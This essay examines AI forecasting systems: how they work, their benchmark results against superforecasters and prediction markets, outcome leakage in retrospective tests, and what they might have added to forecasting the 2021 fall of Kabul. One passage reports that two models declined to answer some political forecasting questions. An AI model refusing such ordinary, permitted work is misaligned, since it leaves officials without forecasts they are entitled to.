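An AI forecaster is a language model, or a system built on one, that gives probabilities for future events. The best public tests of these forecasters use questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and they score successes as well as failures, which avoids one fault of the agencies' review. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were roughly as accurate as expert human forecasters on tournament questions. It is much less certain that they would have given a better forecast for Kabul, because questions about collapsing states can make up only a small part of those tests.

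### How an AI forecaster works

In July 2026, a system built by Cassi AI led ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's public test of AI forecasting. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the system splits a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. It retrieves current documents and discards any that are irrelevant or out of date. Several language models then make forecasts from the rest, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

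Other developers take the median of several forecasts. Suppose five runs of a system in July 2021 had put the chance of Kabul falling before September at 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 40%. The median is 6% and the average is 12.6%. Using the median keeps one absurd answer from distorting the forecast, but here it also ignores the only run that gave much weight to a cascade. Human organisations can also ignore outlying views, as Bill Roggio alleged the intelligence agencies had done with their most pessimistic analysts.

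Metaculus, whose forecasting tournaments now include bots as well as people, publishes the instructions it gives its own bots. Before answering a yes-or-no question, the model has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and how each answer might come about. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but in July 2021 the status quo was a government that held all 34 provincial capitals, so the advice would probably have pushed a low estimate of the chance of collapse even lower.

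### Results against expert forecasters

ForecastBench uses "dataset" questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events, and "market" questions, which come from forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model had an average Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and expected it to close around November 2026.

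The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed sooner. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment about one-off events.

This result should be discounted somewhat because the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its estimate gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

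ForecastBench also supplies the current market price with its market questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested. A system can therefore score well by staying close to the price, but in July 2021 such a system would have repeated the crowds' error about Kabul.

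Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which its bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

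| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The change between 2025 and 2026 is very large, but it does not prove that the teams are now equal, because the spring result is compatible with a true score anywhere from −4.9 to +2.4. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the spring, the bots were slightly behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions and slightly ahead on the 21 numerical ones, but with so few questions this may have been luck.

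Bots have also beaten the human entrants in an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal cup for the first time.

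Prediction markets may be harder to beat than individual experts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions but trailed the market consensus on a harder set. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) found that every model they tested trailed market prices on 144 questions. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) found that the leading models were about level with the market on 54 questions. Their models could choose their own searches, whereas those in ForecastGym all worked from the same stored results, which may explain part of the difference. On Wang and colleagues' full set of 287 questions, the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than that from always answering 50%.

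### How much the scores depend on rare breaks

The Metaculus and ForecastBench reports do not give the number of questions about governments falling. The 297 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament covered 17 categories, from geopolitics to sport, and Metaculus's two examples of typical questions are about Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. Professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions. If one question in 50 were about a sudden political break, the comparison with professionals would include about two such questions.

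Some tests exclude most questions about events that seem unlikely. Tao and colleagues wanted questions whose answers were still uncertain, so they dropped every market priced below 10% or above 90%. That rule would have excluded a market that matched the superforecasters' 6% forecast for Kabul.

A system can also be consistently wrong about rare breaks without losing its place on a leaderboard. Suppose that the evidence supports a 20% chance on each such question and a system always says 6%. Its expected Brier score is then worse by:

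(0.20 − 0.06)² ≈ 0.02 per question

If one question in 100 is of this kind, the system's overall average rises by only 0.0002. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters in October 2025 was a hundred times as large. A government that bought the top-ranked system could not tell from its rank whether the system had this fault.

One recent miss resembles Kabul. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. An AI did solve one, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.90. As with Kabul, one event is weak evidence of bad calibration, but Alexander says forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year.

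Yes-or-no scores can also miss errors in forecasts of quantities. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had programs play the strategy game Freeciv against each other, stopped the games partway and asked language models to forecast ranges for quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or territory. More capable models gave better ranges at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models still did better.

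The cause was growth that sped up and then suddenly ended. More capable models detected the acceleration and extended it, so the upper ends of their forecast ranges were far too high. Forecasters are not penalized for this error on a question such as "Will the treasury exceed 100 coins?", because one who expects 200 coins and one who expects two million both answer yes. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. When they asked one model about Brazil in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still extended the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

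In Afghanistan, the trend changed in the opposite direction. The Taliban's gains had slowed by mid-July, and the danger was that they would suddenly accelerate, so these results do not show that a stronger model would have done worse at forecasting the fall of Kabul. But the Brazilian forecast looks like the agencies' estimates. The agencies' analysts had also noted that a cascade was possible, then given dates that made little allowance for it.

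### Tests on armed conflict

Language models did much worse in the tests closest to the Afghan case than in the tournaments. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked two models whether deaths in a conflict would rise at least 30% above their recent level within 30 days. The test covered 22 countries, not including Afghanistan, and the models received only the country's name and the dates.

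Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least English-language coverage relative to the amount of violence. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, the most heavily covered countries, and so missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching escalations without false alarms, Llama scored 0.37 and GPT-4o 0.33. A simple statistical model scored 0.40 using eleven facts about the previous month's violence, without being given the country's identity.

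Nemkova concludes that the language models sorted countries into violent and peaceful ones instead of forecasting. The Fragile States Index had much the same weakness when used to predict the timing of state collapse.

Giving the models recent counts of violent events made their overall scores worse (0.25 for Llama and 0.17 for GPT-4o). An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), found that retrieved information improved some measures, including estimates of deaths, so the effect of extra data probably depends on how a system presents it. Both models Nemkova tested were much weaker than the best models of 2026, and neither could search for news, so her results don't show that current systems would fail, though they are a reason to test those systems on conflicts.

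Newer models have also had trouble with geopolitics. Wang and colleagues tested eight, and access to documents improved every model's overall score, but on geopolitical questions it helped little or did harm on average. They suggest that coverage before a political event is largely commentary and competing predictions, so a search returns other people's guesses. When the published consensus was wrong, as with forecasts that overestimated a film's opening, the models followed it and treated the few dissenting forecasts as remote possibilities. In July 2021, a search for expert opinion on Kabul would mostly have returned estimates that its fall was months or years away.

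Two of the eight models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones. An official who asked such a system whether an allied government was about to fall might get no forecast.

### Why Afghanistan is a poor retrospective test

Giving a current model the news up to 1 July 2021 and asking it when Kabul will fall would prove very little, because the model's training data includes the answer.

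Telling a language model to ignore what happened after a cutoff date does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because the model cannot reliably tell which parts of its knowledge come from after that date. A model might give Kabul a 60% chance of falling and cite only reports from June 2021, and a reader could not tell whether the number came from those reports or from the model's memory of the outcome.

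Searches can leak the outcome as well. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the pandemic. Although the pages may be old, today's search engine chooses which ones to show first. A search for Afghan news from June 2021 could similarly favour the few articles that turned out to be right about surrender deals, so the model would not have to pick them out, which was the hardest part of the analyst's job. Websites also update old pages without changing the date. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, the results all but revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions, despite the date limits.

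The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Metaculus's question about the presidential palace in Kabul ran until September 2026 and could close early only if the Taliban captured the building. If a researcher in 2024 had tested a model only on questions that had already closed, including this one would have revealed that the Taliban had captured the palace. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test had this flaw.

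Questions written afterwards can reveal the outcome more subtly. Hardly anyone in June 2021 would have thought to ask whether Zaranj would be the first provincial capital to fall. Testing a forecaster on Afghanistan at all also hints at the collapse, because few people would have chosen that case if the government had survived the summer.

### Designs that reduce leakage

The safest way to test AI forecasters is to ask them about future events and wait for the outcomes, as in the Metaculus tournaments. If governments fall suddenly only once or twice a year, however, collecting enough cases would take many years, and the AI systems will have changed long before then.

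Tao and colleagues stored search results so that later experiments would involve less waiting. From 14 September 2026, they ran searches on 150 open questions every two days for two weeks. Once the answers were known, they could give the same evidence to different models. The stored pages contain nothing written after the searches, so they can't leak later information. But the test is only safe from leaks for models released before the questions opened, because a newer model may have the outcomes in its training data.

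Wang and colleagues test forecasters as of a chosen past date. They combine about 20 million news pages that a crawler captured before 1 July 2026 with a live web search. A second model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, screens the live pages for later information. It withheld 16% of roughly 300,000 pages. A closer check of a sample of about 3,000 pages found only 14 that revealed later information but had passed the first screening. This design also needs a date after the models' training, so it cannot test forecasts from 2021.

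*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* tries to repair the forecast itself, using a program that splits the model's reasoning into separate claims and checks when each could first have been known. The model then redoes the forecast without any claims that could only have been known after the forecast date. This should catch a sentence about Ghani's flight in a forecast dated July. It would have more trouble with a model that selected only genuine July reports that pointed towards collapse, because every claim would pass the date check.

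The remaining way to test an AI forecaster on Afghanistan would be to train a capable model only on text from before August 2021. The developers would have to remove every misdated page, and they would already know the outcome when they chose their prompts and settings. The test would also produce a forecast of only one event, which could not establish the model's calibration, just as the fall of Kabul alone could not establish the superforecasters' calibration.

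Simulated worlds avoid contamination entirely. A researcher can also reload a Freeciv game, change one decision and replay it hundreds of times, which is impossible with a real event like the Afghan collapse. But simulations are less realistic, because a simulated garrison surrenders only for reasons a programmer has put into the game.

### The Afghan errors in an AI system

Nobody has run a current AI forecaster on the Afghan data under fair conditions, so we can only infer its likely errors. Some test results provide evidence about them.

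An AI forecaster could easily have found both the inflated official figures and the auditors' doubts about them, but it would have had to decide which to believe. Wang and colleagues found that several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement. They treat this as an error, which it usually is. In Afghanistan, however, the officials were wrong and the people answering telephones in the districts were often right, so training models to trust official sources would have made the forecast for Kabul worse.

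When a scale is relabelled, as those used to rate Afghan units were, a program that joins the numbers without checking the definitions can produce a misleading series. A language model has an advantage here over an ordinary statistical model because it can process the documents that explain the change, but only if its search finds them.

The loyalties of garrison commanders are harder to assess, because reading more documents cannot reveal a promise that a police chief made to an elder in private. Published sources did contain indirect signs, such as the replacement of local police chiefs by young outsiders, but a system asked whether Kabul will fall would not obviously have a reason to look up the ages of district police commanders.

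A lack of local sources would probably have made this worse. Wang and colleagues' news archive contains only English pages. Nemkova found 64 English-language articles per violent event in Israel and 0.3 per event in Myanmar. She did not measure Afghanistan. American readers followed it more closely than Myanmar, but reporters in Kabul were not covering every besieged district.

Search results can affect an AI forecaster's accuracy more than the choice of model. Tao and colleagues gave the same models results from four search services, and the choice of service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between models. Where the models were furthest behind the market, missing a piece of public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading one. Useful public information existed in 2021, such as the Long War Journal's June report on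 the surrender deals.

### Ten reports from one source

A system that reads hundreds of documents can become too confident if many of them repeat the same claim. Take an analyst, human or artificial, who starts at even odds on whether the Afghan army will hold. Ten reports arrive, and each is twice as likely to appear if the army will hold as if it will collapse. If the reports are independent, the analyst should multiply the odds by two for each one:

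1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%

If all ten repeat one official briefing, they contain only one piece of evidence. The odds are then 2 to 1, or 67%.

The mistake also makes later evidence almost useless. Suppose that an eleventh report comes from somebody outside a besieged garrison and favours collapse by 4 to 1:

| Separate sources behind the ten reports | Chance the army holds | Chance after the eleventh report |
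|---|---|---|
| Ten | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Three | 89% | 67% |
| One | 67% | 33% |

After the news from the garrison, an analyst who had correctly traced the ten reports to one briefing would expect a collapse, while one who had counted the reports separately would barely change their forecast.

Afghan data passed from one source to another in this way. Schroden based an estimate on the official troop count, and Business Recorder's article cited Schroden, so a reader who found all three had only one independent count.

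Tao and colleagues merge near-identical search results so that repeated coverage does not count as extra evidence. This works for a wire story that 50 newspapers have copied, but probably not for articles by ten journalists who attended the same briefing and wrote it up in their own words. To recognize that those articles share a source, a system would have to trace each claim to the person who first made it, and journalists do not always name that person.

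Combined forecasts call for the same caution. Ten runs of one model on the same set of articles are not independent, so their agreement should add little confidence. Adding more systems does not always help either. According to Wilson, a team of the ten best Metaculus bots almost matched the professionals in the summer of 2026, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below them. Most of that difference probably comes from the weaker bots' forecasts.

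### What an AI forecaster could have added

The best argument for using AI in 2021 would have been speed. The situation changed daily between 6 and 15 August, and a system could have produced a new forecast every morning or even every hour. Such frequent updates need not take much computation. In Tao and colleagues' replays, models that carried short notes from one forecast to the next scored about as well as models that reread all the evidence, while processing half as much text. But the notes mainly made forecasts steadier, which is a drawback when provincial capitals start to fall and forecasts need to change quickly.

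Reading widely also seems to help. Among Wang and colleagues' eight models, those that opened more pages per question gained more from search (a correlation of 0.83). An AI system could have compared the reports of surrenders from Laghman, Paktia and the north on the day they appeared, which would have taken a small team of analysts many hours.

An AI forecaster's ability to answer conditional questions is more doubtful. Officials could have asked in July 2021 how likely Kabul was to fall within two weeks if three provincial capitals fell first, and kept the answer until they needed it. But according to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found around November 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, and they were preparing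 a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead an official who wants to know what a decision will cause. The fear that an evacuation would trigger a collapse is a good example. Suppose that there is a 10% chance the government is already close to falling. Washington orders an evacuation 80% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it is not. Kabul falls in 70% of the first cases and 5% of the second, whether or not anybody evacuates. Then:

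Chance of a fall, given an evacuation: (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36%

Chance of a fall, given no evacuation: (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 7%

An official who saw 36% and 7% might conclude that evacuating was reckless, although in this example it has no effect. The numbers differ because governments evacuate when things look bad. A system could better estimate the effect of evacuating by making separate forecasts for a strong and a weak government. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this but that nobody has studied how well it works.

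A written record of dated probabilities would have been valuable regardless of how accurate the forecasts were. Much of the argument about 2021 is about what analysts believed before the collapse, and such a record would have settled it. It would also have preserved the original version of the forecast that a State Department security officer described as watered down.

Scoring can create bad incentives when many questions depend on one event. A bot that answered 100% to every question about the fall of Kabul, Ghani's flight and the loss of the embassy would have had a perfect record in August 2021. If the true chance was 20%, that bot would have been badly wrong four times out of five, but among hundreds of forecasters someone will take that gamble and win. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster who gambles in this way is much more likely to top a leaderboard than an honest one.

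The tournaments and benchmarks described here rely on public information, so they do not test whether AI would improve forecasts inside an intelligence agency. Brenner, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, argues that AI will improve short-term political forecasting but will not eliminate strategic surprise, because the necessary data are often missing, corrupted or classified, and adversaries can plant false information. Brenner also does not expect AI to end the politicisation of intelligence. Brenner does not test these claims, but they fit Afghanistan well, since a better model could not have replaced the reports that stopped when the American bases closed.

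An agency could test the effect directly by having analysts forecast the same dated questions with and without an AI system. It would include governments that looked stable as well as those in trouble, and record every probability before the outcome. The unaided analysts matter most, because without them nobody could tell whether a good forecast came from the system or from an easy question.
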